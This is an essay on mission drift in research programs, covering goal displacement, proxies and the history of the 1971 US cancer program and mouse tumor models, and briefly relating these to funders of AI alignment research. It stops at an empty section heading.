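# Mission drift in mission-oriented research programs, and what it suggests for AI alignment

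## What mission-oriented research is and what counts as drift

A mission-oriented research program is a funded body of research whose stated purpose is a practical outcome, not just knowledge. Its mission is that outcome, such as a cure for cancer, electricity from nuclear fusion, or a military technology that no rival has. Mission drift occurs when a program's work moves away from its mission without a reasoned decision that the move serves that mission or a better one. Critics have accused several famous programs of drift. It is often hard to tell whether they are right, partly because good research changes direction as people learn, and partly because writers use both "mission" and "drift" in more than one way.

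Space and military agencies used the phrase "mission-oriented" for decades, and economists had taken it up by the late 1960s, according to the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*. The phrase became popular again in the late 2010s, this time for problems such as climate change. In September 2025 the OECD counted 241 active missions. It also reported that the term lacks a clear definition, and it warned of "mission-washing", which means calling an ordinary project a mission to benefit from enthusiasm for missions.

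Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, use four criteria that the OECD published in 2021. A mission involves people from different fields and sectors, addresses a grand challenge, has a deadline with measurable milestones, and carries some risk. They judge that the American cancer program that began in 1971 meets all four, as do a Swedish plan to build a million homes in ten years and a Clinton administration drive to raise homeownership to 67.5%. The two housing programs were not research programs. The definition at the start of this section is narrower than the OECD's because it covers only research, but it is also looser because it includes research that has a practical purpose and no deadline.

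### Research for use and research for understanding

The usual contrast is with research that people fund for knowledge alone. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, traces the standard version of that contrast to Vannevar Bush, who led American research during the Second World War and in 1945 set out a plan for peacetime science in the report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Two of Bush's claims stuck. One was that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that any attempt to mix in practical aims will drive the basic work out. The other was that basic research sets the pace for technology, with discoveries passing down a line from basic research to applied research, then to development and production. (In medicine, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments and getting those treatments used now goes by the name of translational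 research.)

Stokes's counterexample was Louis Pasteur, who in his mature work wanted both to understand microbes at the most fundamental level and to do something about spoiled wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. He would belong at both ends of a line from basic to applied research. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two separate questions, whether the researcher is seeking fundamental understanding and whether the researcher is considering use.

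| | Use not considered | Use considered |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | Stokes gave this cell no name, but said it was not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric lighting) |

Research for knowledge alone belongs in Bohr's cell. A mission-oriented program belongs in the right-hand column and can span both of its cells. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the 1997 book that made the scheme famous, Stokes argued that government and science could rebuild their strained relationship only once they understood what was wrong with Bush's picture. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that Stokes did not say that everyone should work in Pasteur's cell or that governments should favor it, though readers often take the table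 as a ranking with Pasteur at the top.

The table doesn't work as a test for drift either. Irving Langmuir, at General Electric, became fascinated by the surfaces of the company's electronic components and worked out their physics. The work won him a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years. Edison, by contrast, heated a filament in a vacuum, recorded an effect now named after him, and went back to making lamps. Stokes repeats Nathan Rosenberg's observation that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about what he saw. A supervisor worried about drift would have approved of Edison and might have stopped Langmuir, which would have been a mistake. Whether basic research inside a practical program counts as drift depends on whether anyone has a reason, tied to the mission, for doing it.

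Some projects are hard to classify because the funder and the researcher would answer the question about use differently. In 1948 a reporter for *Fortune* went to a meeting of the American Physical Society and found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80 percent of the papers. Presumably the Navy had uses in mind for the work and many of the physicists did not. Bush's claim about the pace of technology made this arrangement comfortable for both. If all good basic research eventually leads to technology, any project can count as serving any mission, and nobody can show that a program has drifted from its mission. Stokes thought the post-war bargain was Faustian because a society that pays for pure science on the promise of practical results will eventually ask where they are.

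### Displacement, succession and the view from outside

Sociologists were writing about drift in parties, charities and government offices long before the current interest in missions. Their main term for it is goal displacement, in which a means, a rule or an organization's survival takes the place of the end it should serve. Miński (2017) points out in *Robert Michels jako prekursor socjologii organizacji* that American scholars credit Robert Michels with discovering it. Michels himself asked a narrower question, which was why socialist parties and trade unions that existed to spread democracy ended up under the control of a few officials.

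*Oligarchy*, extracts from Michels's book *Political Parties*, describes how officials who started as servants of union and party members escaped their control. In the early English labor movement, many unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation. As the work grew more complicated, it required people who knew some law and could write a good letter, so unions and parties began to train and pay their officials. The German socialists had a school for them in Berlin from 1906. Ordinary members could no longer follow the details and settled for summary reports. None of this required bad faith, and members even had an argument for it. Organization was the only way to reach socialism, they reasoned, so the party's revolutionary content lay in its organization, and democracy had to give way when the two conflicted. Organization had become untouchable because it was seen as the means to socialism.

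Michels summarized his view as "Who says organization, says oligarchy" and called it a law. His evidence came mainly from European labor movements over a few decades, which is too narrow to establish a law, and the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* describes the oligarchic tendency as the hypothesis from which he started. He also allowed for a partial remedy, since such movements produce some members who keep asking "Why?" of every institution, against their leaders' wishes.

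Robert Merton, an American sociologist, described displacement on the smaller scale of the office. An office needs its staff to follow rules and teaches them to do so, and in time they come to value the rules for their own sake. In Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." Such staff cope badly when circumstances change. Philip Selznick's writings help to explain why people also grow attached to the organization itself. Drawing on them, *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (2015) describes organizations as both technical bodies with economic goals and bearers of values, which come from their members and from their role in society. These two sides are in continual tension. In a research program, attachment to the organization may hold people to a mission when money is easier to get elsewhere, but it may also keep them defending a laboratory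 that no longer serves its purpose.

In goal succession, by contrast, an organization openly adopts a new goal after reaching the old one or giving it up. The standard example is the American polio charity later known as the March of Dimes. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recounts how the charity won a two-decade struggle and then had to ask what its volunteers should do next. Clear cases are rare because most organizations never reach their goals. Changing course partway is more common. Either kind of change is a justified reorientation if the people in charge make it openly, for reasons that others can check against the mission or an announced new one.

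All these definitions treat drift as a fact about what an organization does, but *Anchors Aweigh*, a theoretical management paper by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines it as a discontinuity that audiences perceive between an organization's actions and its image. Audiences then judge separately whether the organization is still authentic and whether it is responding to changes around it. Changes that leaders coordinate and announce look more authentic than scattered changes that staff make on their own. Observers saw Google's move into robotics and biotechnology as an intentional extension of the business, even though these fields are far from organizing the world's information, but General Motors' car brands lost their credibility when the company let them overlap in price. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drifting effectively* (2019), Grimes says that the study does not recommend drift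 for its own sake, but that a shift can benefit an organization if its leaders handle it skillfully.

*Anchors Aweigh* offers propositions and illustrations, not tests, and most of the illustrations are companies. For judging a research program, it is useful mainly as a warning about relying on outside opinion, which is evidence of how well a program has explained itself. Outsiders can miss that a director with a good press office has abandoned the mission, or think a team is lost when it has quietly dropped a failing approach for an excellent reason. Whether a program has drifted, in the sense defined at the start, depends on the reasons for the change.

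Grimes and colleagues propose that organizations are most likely to depart from their core business when they have very little spare money, because they adapt to what funders want, or a great deal of it, because pet projects flourish. This would be worth testing on research programs. If it holds for them, neither a tight budget nor a generous one protects a program's mission.

### Why research is especially exposed

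Drift in a research program is hard to detect early from its results. The OECD observes that the difficulties of running a mission are apparent immediately, while its outcomes become visible only in the middle to long run. A program can therefore spend many years on the wrong work before anyone can tell from the results, and by then the officials who approved the work may well have left their posts.

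Funders mostly cannot judge the work themselves. Henrekson and colleagues identify seven problems with mission policies, including policymakers' lack of information, the self-interest of agencies, and the capture of missions by groups that profit from them. They do not claim to draw general conclusions from their three historical cases alone, and the OECD dismisses much of the academic criticism, including their edited volume, as traditional pro-market argument that does not fit how missions work in practice. That dispute is largely about whether governments should run missions at all. The critics seem plainly right about the narrower problem of information, since a legislature has to consult tumor biologists to assess a proposal in tumor biology.

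So funders turn to other scientists, who have their own standards. A researcher's next paper, job and grant depend on what colleagues in the field find sound and interesting, which only partly overlaps with what the mission needs. How much the difference matters depends on who picks the projects. With an investigator-initiated grant, such as the R01 of the US National Institutes of Health, the researcher proposes the project and peers rate it. Some agencies instead rely on a program manager, an official who designs a research program, picks its teams and can change or end their projects.

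American scientists pressed early for peer control of research. Stokes recounts that one of Bush's advisory panels wanted a national research foundation with a board of scientists that would choose its own director and spend from a long-term endowment instead of relying on the annual budget. Bush dropped the endowment but kept the board's power to choose the director. According to Stokes, the aim was to keep the wartime flow of public money while sharply reducing the government's say over the content of research.

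In research, unlike most lines of work, failure alone does not show that a program has drifted, because people expect much research to fail. The OECD's criteria include risk in the definition of a mission, so a program's outcome does not reliably show how well it was run. An outsider who sees no cure after twenty years cannot tell from that alone whether the problem was too hard or the work did not address it.

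### Three routes to drift

Most charges of drift describe one of three things. The simplest is that a proxy replaces the goal. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the mission, and programs need proxies because the real outcome takes too long to observe. A proxy's usefulness depends on its predictive validity, meaning how well results on the proxy forecast results on the real goal, which researchers often express as a correlation. A cancer program drifts this way if it keeps rewarding drugs for shrinking tumors in mice whether or not patients live longer. Specific, demanding targets raise performance, but they can also draw effort away from whatever they leave out.

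Tractability substitution means working on an easier problem instead of the one the mission needs solved. An example would be a fusion laboratory that kept refining its plasma measurements while nobody worked on the materials a power station requires. In the closely related streetlight effect, people search where data and tools are plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. Starting with an easier problem is often sensible, and sometimes it is the only way to reach the harder one, but it becomes substitution when nobody returns to the harder problem.

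An organization can also start to pursue its own survival instead of its mission, as when a space agency that has reached its destination chooses the next one to keep its centers open. Outsiders will find this hard to prove, since an agency has to survive to do anything useful. The need to survive also encourages the other kinds of drift, because an agency that must defend its budget every year has good reason to prefer problems it can solve soon and measures that will show progress.

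A safeguard is a rule or practice meant to prevent, reveal or correct mission drift. Some apply to a single project. A go/no-go milestone, for example, is a result that a project must achieve by a set date to keep its funding. Others cover a whole field. The decadal survey, for example, is a report published every ten years in which a US scientific community ranks its priorities for government funders.

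Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, have a practical reason to study these precedents. Part of their mission concerns systems more capable than any they can test today, so they have to judge progress by proxies, and they depend heavily on researchers' views of which problems matter. Funders of cancer and fusion research have faced similar difficulties for half a century or more, long enough for others to examine what they tried and how it turned out.

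## Stating the mission: the War on Cancer from 1971

For more than fifty years, people have argued about whether the American cancer program that began in 1971 went off course. They often talk past each other because its founders never settled what the program was for. Some founders promised a cure within a few years. The officials who ran the program wanted to reduce cancer cases and deaths, and many of the scientists it funded thought they first had to understand the disease.

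### How the Act came about

The federal government founded the National Cancer Institute (NCI) in 1937, and by 1970 it was part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose husband had died of cancer, thought it was doing too little. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, gives her most of the credit for the idea of a new national effort. In his account, a small, powerful group of private citizens got the law through Congress even though NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed it.

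In April 1970 the Senate authorized a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, chaired by the investment banker Benno Schmidt. In its report that December, the Panel found research spending grossly inadequate, argued that recent advances had opened promising new lines of work, and recommended a new government agency. Senator Ralph Yarborough, who chaired the hearing, complained that the federal government was spending 89 cents per American on cancer research that year and $125 on the war in Indochina.

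In his State of the Union address in January 1971, President Nixon asked for another $100 million to fight cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* recounts that he also asked for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon." Sidney Farber, a Boston physician and former president of the American Cancer Society, had already said that the country was "so close to a cure for cancer" and lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing, according to Henrekson and colleagues.

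Farber wanted a large, coordinated assault under public direction. Leaf (2004), in *Why We're Losing The War On Cancer (And How to Win it)*, quotes his testimony to Congress that the 325,000 patients who would die that year could not wait for full understanding. Farber pointed out that doctors had used vaccination, digitalis and aspirin long before anyone knew how they worked. Leaf describes an opposing alliance of nearly all the medical societies, the medical schools and the three biggest cancer hospitals, which welcomed federal money but wanted very little direction with it. Some scientists also objected to the comparison with the moon landing. Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, said that an all-out push for a cure would be like attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

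The Senate passed its bill by 79 votes to 1 in July, and the House passed a different one by 350 to 5 in November. Nixon signed the compromise on December 23, 1971. The NCI stayed inside NIH, as the scientists had wanted, but its director could now send a budget request straight to the President, and a three-member panel under Schmidt would oversee the program. The Act also required the NCI to carry out "cancer control," meaning work to get prevention, diagnosis and treatment to the public. Kaluzny and O'Brien (2020), in *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*, note that the Act did not mandate funding for that work, and that public health leaders had to go back to Congress in 1973 to get money for it.

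Leaf sums up the fight over direction as "Farber lost." The early budgets mostly support this. Schmidt gave the figures in a speech that The Cancer Letter's *National TV Attack on Cancer Program Gets Response From Schmidt* reported in June 1974. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Year | NCI cancer spending ($ million) | Research grants ($ million) | Grants as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
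| 1970 | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| 1971 | 232 | 89 | 38% |
| 1972 | 378 | 120 | 32% |
| 1973 | 432 | 160 | 37% |
| 1974 | 589 | 217.7 | 37% |

Spending more than tripled in four years, but the share going to research grants, for which scientists mostly propose their own projects, hardly changed. In 1974 these grants received more than twice as much money as research contracts, which NCI staff used when they wanted to specify the work themselves. Several basic scientists, including the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria, nevertheless said on national television that the cancer program was taking money from basic research, and Schmidt conceded that other NIH institutes had suffered cuts. Harold Amos, a Harvard member of the NCI's advisory board, thought that "a person with a pure idea" had a worse chance of funding than before 1971. So the scientists kept most of the control they had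 asked for, but many still felt that the program was pushing them toward applied work.

### A cure by 1976

Henrekson and colleagues say the mission was to find a cure by 1976, the two-hundredth anniversary of American independence. *The war on cancer* (Brennan, Federico and Dyer, 2010) says that Nixon announced that goal himself, but *A document in perspective*, by the editors of the Cancer History Project in The Cancer Letter, attributes the promise to the Act's most optimistic boosters. If the editors are right, critics have been holding the program to a deadline that came from the campaign to promote the Act.

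By this reading the program failed, as some officials foresaw early on. In 1975 Charles Edwards, a senior federal health official, called its premise "politically attractive, but scientifically dubious." The American Cancer Society (2026) expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

Doctors did learn to cure some cancers. Brennan and colleagues put the cure rate for childhood cancer at nearly 80 percent, and the outlook for Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer also improved greatly. But these diseases are uncommon. In 1993 cancer killed 529,904 Americans, of whom 1,699 were children under 15. Progress that would rank among the great successes of modern medicine if the mission had been to cure childhood cancer therefore counts for little toward curing cancer in the whole population.

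### Fewer cases and fewer deaths

Frank Rauscher, the NCI's director, described the goal in January 1975 as developing and applying the means to reduce cancer incidence (new cases), illness and deaths in the American population. He gave no date or amount for the reductions. Most of the progress he reported was in other measures, such as early detection of tumors and five-year survival. Commenting on the report in The Cancer Letter, Otis Brawley, a cancer epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, points out that these are surrogates for fewer deaths.

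One of the projects Rauscher praised was a breast cancer screening program run by the NCI and the American Cancer Society, which screened up to 270,000 women a year and was finding many small tumors. Two years later, a pathologist reviewed 506 of the smallest lesions and concluded that 66 were not cancer. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy. Cancer statistics count such women as patients whose cancer was caught early and who survived.

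That problem is central to the best-known attack on the program, *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986). Bailar and Smith found that someone who chose carefully among the available measures could show anything from overwhelming success to disaster. Annual cancer deaths rose by 56 percent between 1962 and 1982. Much of the increase came from a larger and older population, and the age-adjusted death rate, which applies each year's death rates by age to one fixed population, rose by only 8.7 percent. Five-year survival improved slightly, but Bailar and Smith distrusted the survival figures because screening adds harmless growths to the count of patients. In trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more tumors, found them earlier and recorded better survival, yet about as many people died as in the unscreened groups.

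They chose age-adjusted mortality for all cancers combined, since death is the outcome people care about most and the hardest to redefine. They wrote that by this measure, 35 years of effort focused on treatment had been "a qualified failure," and that more of the money should go to prevention. They also noted that the NCI had adopted the same measure for its new goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000, but still used survival rates to describe its past progress.

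The journal printed several replies. One correspondent objected that many of the people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed between 1972 and 1975, too early for the new program to have helped them. This serious objection applies to any research program whose results take a decade to reach patients. Another correspondent showed that death rates had fallen since 1950 in every age group under 50 and risen among older people, so the combined rate hid a real gain. Colleagues had also urged Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer, which was rising because of smoking. Excluding it turned an 8 percent increase since 1950 into a 13 percent decrease. Bailar and Smith refused to accept that as progress, and when they also removed stomach and cervical cancer, whose decline had little to do with treatment, almost no change remained.

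Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, repeated the analysis with 1970 as the starting year. The 1994 death rate was 6.0 percent above the 1970 rate but 1.0 percent below its 1991 peak. They predicted that the rate would keep falling, mainly because Americans had been giving up smoking, and they saw little reason to withdraw the earlier verdict on treatment. Bailar suggested giving prevention two-thirds of the NCI's budget, which he called a "rubber number" in The Cancer Letter. Henrekson and colleagues report that prevention's share of the budget instead fell from 11 to 7 percent between 2000 and 2010.

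By 2023 the cancer death rate was 34 percent below its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society. Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer statistics, 2026*, calculate that this averted 4.8 million deaths, compared with the number there would have been if rates had stayed at their peak. Measuring from the peak makes the program look somewhat better. Joining the later decline to Bailar and Gornik's series puts the rate roughly 29 percent below its 1970 level, which is a big change but well short of the halving that the NCI had hoped to see by 2000.

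How much of this is due to research is a separate question. *Estimation of cancer deaths averted from prevention, screening and treatment efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) modeled five cancers: breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate. Science News' *Cancer screening and quitting smoking have saved nearly 6 million lives* reports the study's estimate that 5.9 million deaths were averted, 80 percent of them through prevention and screening. Treatment averted the rest, a little over a million. About 3.45 million of the averted deaths were from lung cancer, and reduced smoking accounted for 98 percent of those. The 80 percent figure does not apply to cancer as a whole, because the model excludes leukemia, lymphoma and childhood cancer, where treatment helped patients most.

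Two other estimates put lung cancer's share of the decline in all cancer deaths at around half. Researchers at the American Cancer Society (2025) calculated that lower smoking rates averted more than 3.8 million lung cancer deaths between 1970 and 2022, over 51 percent of the estimated reduction in all cancer deaths, according to Patient Care Online's *Decline in Smoking Averted Nearly 4 Million Lung Cancer Deaths* (2025). Among men, lung cancer accounted for 47 percent of the fall in cancer mortality from 1990 to 2019, according to *Trends in US Adult Smoking Prevalence, 2011 to 2022*.

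The NCI can claim only part of the credit for the decline in smoking. Smoking prevalence fell from 42 percent in 1964, seven years before the Act, to 11 percent in 2023. In 1973 the NCI's advisory board sent the President a resolution asking for limits on tar and nicotine in cigarettes. The White House ignored it, and the board passed it again the next year. The NCI's later plan for 1985 to 2000 targeted tobacco among other causes of cancer, but Kaluzny and O'Brien judge that the effort to carry it out was too small to have a major effect on smoking rates.

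Incidence, the other half of Rauscher's goal, has not improved much. Siegel and colleagues report that the rate for women rose gradually from 1978 to 2022, while the rate for men has been stable since 2014. Better detection accounts for some of this. Reported prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990 as doctors adopted a new blood test, with no visible effect on deaths. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the rise is real, so incidence is a poor target for a mission.

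### Understanding the disease

Schmidt said in 1995 that the Panel had always known basic research had to come first, because nobody knew what cancer was. The program's defenders rely on this point. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, argued that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, whereas cancer researchers in 1971 lacked the science to engineer anything. Within a few years of the Act, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop found that normal genes in the body's own cells can cause cancer when they mutate. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* also cites the institutions that came out of the program, starting with the first 15 cancer centers. Fred Appelbaum, deputy director of the Seattle center, says it would not exist without the Act.

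Understanding did grow. By Leaf's count, researchers had published 1.56 million papers by 2004, and Americans had spent close to $200 billion in public, charitable and company money, adjusted for inflation. Leaf took those numbers as a sign that the search for knowledge had become an end in itself, the displacement of goals that Merton described in offices. He blamed the way research was rewarded. The NCI's main grant, the R01, averaged $338,000 in 2003 and went almost entirely to people studying narrow genetic or molecular mechanisms. Jean-Pierre Issa, a leukemia researcher in Houston, described to him a cycle in which a scientist changes one gene in a mouse, sees a dramatic effect, publishes in a leading journal, and wins the next grant on the strength of the paper. Issa's colleague Leonard Zwelling said, "The incentives are not aligned with the goals." Leaf thought the same rewards partly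 explained the heavy use of mouse studies and the neglect of metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body.

Leaf's evidence is mostly testimony from three months of interviews, and he acknowledged that the great majority of the people he met were optimistic about their progress. He had no cancer program with different incentives for comparison. But the insiders who complained to him had built careers in the system and had little to gain by criticizing it, and their description matches how investigator-initiated grants usually work.

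Survival figures since then have strengthened the defenders' case. Between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021, five-year survival rose from 32 to 62 percent for myeloma, from 16 to 35 percent for metastatic melanoma, and from 2 to 10 percent for metastatic lung cancer. Earlier detection is a weaker explanation for gains among patients whose cancer has already spread, although better scans can move patients between stages and raise average survival in each. The newer drugs draw on decades of molecular biology and immunology. Bailar and Leaf wrote before these results were available. But some defenders overstate the results. Memorial Sloan Kettering describes metastatic melanoma as curable in more than half of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a national five-year survival rate of 35 percent.

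The claim that basic biology had to come first is weaker. Brennan and colleagues, who work on childhood cancer, write that laboratory studies did little for children with cancer over five decades. Doctors raised survival by enrolling more than 90 percent of these children in coordinated trials, compared with 3 percent of adult patients, and steadily adjusting combinations of drugs. This is close to what Farber had asked for. Campaigns against cigarettes also didn't require anyone to identify a cancer gene first. The defenders are probably right about common cancers that have spread, but that doesn't explain why prevention had such a small place in the program.

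Another drawback of making understanding the mission is that a funded program can hardly fail at it. Someone who thinks the Act was about knowledge will see no drift in the 1.56 million papers, while someone who thinks it was about cures will see them almost entirely as drift.

### Rewriting the 1971 mission

For others to check a mission statement, it has to name an outcome, a population, a date and a measure, and say who may revise it. The founders of the cancer program could have written something like this:

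> By 1990, the death rate from all cancers combined among U.S. residents will be at least 10 percent below its 1970 level. The National Center for Health Statistics will calculate the rate from death certificates, adjust it to the age distribution of the 1970 population, and publish it every year, with separate figures by age group and for lung cancer. Only Congress may change the target or the date, and only after the program's advisory board has published its reasons for recommending the change.

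The statement uses deaths as the outcome because screening can inflate both case counts and survival. It covers the whole population so that success with a rare cancer isn't mistaken for progress against cancer overall, while the separate figures still show that success. It fixes the reference population in advance because the choice can change the result. Bailar and Gornik noted that officials had recently presented rates adjusted to the 1940 population, which was younger and therefore made the trend look better. An agency outside the NCI calculates the rates, so the people being judged cannot change the measure.

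Twenty years is a long time to wait for results, but an earlier assessment would mostly have measured the effects of 1960s treatment. Congress would therefore also need earlier indicators. In 1990, a committee that the NCI convened at the Senate's request recommended tracking "portents of change," such as falling tobacco use, and advances in knowledge alongside deaths and cases. Basic research belongs in the plan that accompanies the mission statement, as a means to the goal, with the reason for it stated. If Schmidt's panel believed that the first ten years should go largely to biology, it could have said so in writing and let Farber dispute it publicly.

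The 10 percent is a guess, as any number would have been in 1971. The program would have missed it, since by Bailar and Gornik's figures the 1990 rate was about 7 percent above the 1970 rate. Much of the cause was cigarettes that people had smoked before the Act existed, so blaming the NCI's laboratories would have been unfair. But Congress would have seen the reason in the yearly lung cancer figures throughout the 1970s, while the White House was ignoring the advisory board's resolution on tar and nicotine. A statement of this kind can establish whether the country reached the goal, but finding out how much the program contributed also requires the sort of modeling that Goddard and colleagues did, preferably more often than once in fifty years.

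A bill that set a target death rate and a date for reaching it would also have been harder to pass. Lasker's allies, the medical schools and the President could all support the Act because each could read it as the program they wanted. A more specific bill would probably have lost some of those 350 votes in the House.

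## Choosing a proxy for the goal: mouse models in cancer research

Even a cancer program with a clear mission can't try thousands of chemicals on patients to see which ones help them live longer. Researchers need a proxy to decide which drug to work on next, and they mostly use mice. Scientists have complained about this proxy for decades, and several groups have measured how well it works.

### How a mouse model works

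In the oldest method, researchers transplant a tumor from one rodent into others. Inbred mice are so alike genetically that a tumor from one will usually grow in another of the same strain. The NCI began screening drugs on three rodent tumors transplanted this way in 1955, sixteen years before the National Cancer Act.

An ordinary mouse's immune system would reject a human tumor, so researchers use mice with defective immune systems and call the transplant a xenograft. *Patient-derived xenograft (PDX) models, applications and challenges in cancer research* (Abdolahi, Ghazvinian et al., 2022) describes how to make one directly from a patient. Researchers cut the tumor sample into pieces a few millimeters across, place them under the skin of mice four to eight weeks old, and measure the growth with calipers at least twice a week. A tumor takes two to four months on average to appear. Once it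 reaches one or two cubic centimeters, they transplant it into a second set of mice, then a third, on which they usually test the drugs. A cheaper and faster method replaces the patient's tumor with human cancer cells that have been growing in laboratory dishes, often for years.

In the test, some mice get the drug and others do not. The NCI divided the weight of the treated tumors by the weight of the untreated ones and counted a drug as active if the result was 40 percent or less.

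Genetically engineered mice grow their own tumors. To imitate neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, researchers made a cancer gene overactive in the type of cell where the disease starts. Brennan and colleagues report that the mouse tumors arise in or near the adrenal gland, as in many children, and show signs of making the same hormones. However, they do not spread as often or to the same places.

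Mice became the standard mostly for practical reasons. Inbred animals vary little, so an experiment needs fewer of them and laboratories can compare results. Vishva Dixit, a research executive at the drug company Genentech, told Leaf that the xenograft was "very convenient, easily manipulated" and that "you can assess tumor size just by looking at it." Results came quickly enough to support the cycle of papers and grants described in the previous section. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also accepted mouse results as evidence that a drug was worth trying in people.

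### The complaint in 2004

Dixit was horrified that, by his estimate, 99 percent of investigators used the xenograft. Leaf searched a database of medical papers in 2004, found 150,855 experimental cancer studies on mice, and wrote that very few had led to treatments. The count shows how much work went into mice, but it is a poor measure of failure, since many of those studies were designed to learn how cancer works and never tested a drug.

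His interviews are better evidence. Robert Weinberg of MIT, who discovered the first human oncogene, said scientists had known for ten or twenty years that many xenografts predicted little about patients. He said "the preclinical models of human cancer, in large part, stink." Homer Pearce, who had run cancer research at Eli Lilly, compared the millions of mice that researchers had cured with the meager results in patients whose cancer had spread, and called the models "woefully inadequate." Bruce Chabner of Harvard thought the problem was specific to cancer. He said a compound that cures high blood pressure in a mouse will probably work in people, but switching one gene on or off in a mouse does not reproduce human lung cancer, which has a hundred mutations.

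Weinberg said people kept using mouse models because nobody had a replacement and the FDA still treated these models as the gold standard.

### How well mice predict trials

The NCI was in the best position to check because it had both the mouse and the trial results. Johnson, Decker and colleagues (2001), in *Relationships between drug activity in NCI preclinical in vitro and in vivo*, examined 39 drugs that had gone through xenograft tests and phase II trials, the stage at which doctors first look for an effect on a particular cancer. They counted a trial as positive if tumors shrank by half in at least 20 percent of patients.

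For most cancers, a drug's effect on a type of tumor in mice did not predict its effect on the same type in people. Lung cancer was the exception, with a correlation of 0.81. A drug's effect on breast tumors in mice predicted its effect on human lung, skin and ovarian cancers, but not on human breast cancer. *From human to mouse and back* (Garber, 2009) reports that a 2003 Canadian review reached much the same conclusion.

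Activity across many mouse tumors was a slightly better predictor of activity in patients. Of the 33 drugs that were active in at least a third of their xenograft models, 15 went on to work against two or more human cancers, compared with none of the other six. But Johnson and colleagues chose the one-third cutoff after seeing the data. Also, 21 of the 33 drugs worked against at least one human cancer, compared with two of the other six, a difference that chance could easily produce.

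The small group of six reflects a problem with all such comparisons. Drugs that do badly in mice rarely reach patients, so nobody learns how many of them would have worked. The NCI had also picked its models largely because they responded to drugs doctors already used, and 13 of the 39 drugs were standard treatments. This probably made the models look more predictive than they were.

Other evidence supports the use of mouse models. A 1983 review, *The response to chemotherapy of a variety of human tumour xenografts*, ranked six categories of cancer by how well xenografts responded to the three drugs that worked best on them, and the ranking closely matched the one doctors saw in patients. *Preclinical Metrics Correlate With Drug Activity in Phase II Trials* cites studies in which mice carrying a patient's tumor responded to treatment as that patient did. It also cites an estimate that only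 3.4 percent of experimental cancer drugs win FDA approval, and treats the two findings as a contradiction to explain.

Other estimates of success rates in trials are about as low. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, say that as many as 19 in 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical development never reach the market. Martić-Kehl, Wernery and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of Animal Experiments in Anti-Angiogenic Cancer Drug Development*, put the rate of successful translation from animals to patients at 5 percent in cancer and 20 percent in cardiovascular disease, which fits Chabner's remark about blood pressure. Companies also drop drugs because they are toxic or unlikely to sell, so these rates do not measure the mouse model alone.

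### Whether the mouse results are real

Some mouse findings fail in people because they were never sound in mice. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reports that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark papers before building on them and succeeded with six. When they could not confirm a result, they tried to contact the original authors, exchanged materials, and occasionally repeated the experiment in the authors' own laboratory. Some of the papers that failed had already inspired hundreds of others, and some had led to trials in patients. Amgen had deliberately picked papers that reported something completely new, so more failures were likely. It also did not name the papers, so nobody outside the company could check its work.

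The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did the same kind of check in public. It set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and managed 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) gives as one reason that the data needed to plan a repeat were publicly available for only four of the 193. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85 percent smaller. By a combined standard of five tests, 46 percent of the effects held up.

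Only 3 of 25 positive effects in animals were statistically significant in the same direction when the experiments were repeated, compared with 39 of 72 in experiments without animals. The original effects in animals were smaller, and small effects are harder to repeat, so Errington and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the use of animals itself. The original methods were also weak. Of the 15 animal experiments, only one reported assigning mice to groups at random, and none reported blinding, which means keeping the people who measure the tumors from knowing which mice got the drug.

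These precautions require few resources, and clinical researchers have used them for decades. Martić-Kehl and colleagues examined 232 animal studies of one class of cancer drugs and found no improvement in quality over time, except that more papers declared conflicts of interest. They attribute the increase mainly to journals asking for the declarations. If they are right, journals and funders could probably make blinding and randomization more common by requiring them.

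Kane and Kimmelman caution against addressing only the drugs that work in mice but fail in people. Trials are meant to catch those drugs, but no later step recovers a good drug that failed in mice. Roy Herbst, who ran lung cancer trials in Houston, told Leaf he was sure that good drugs were often lost this way. A stricter standard for mouse results would waste fewer trials but might reject more good drugs.

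### What a small loss of validity costs

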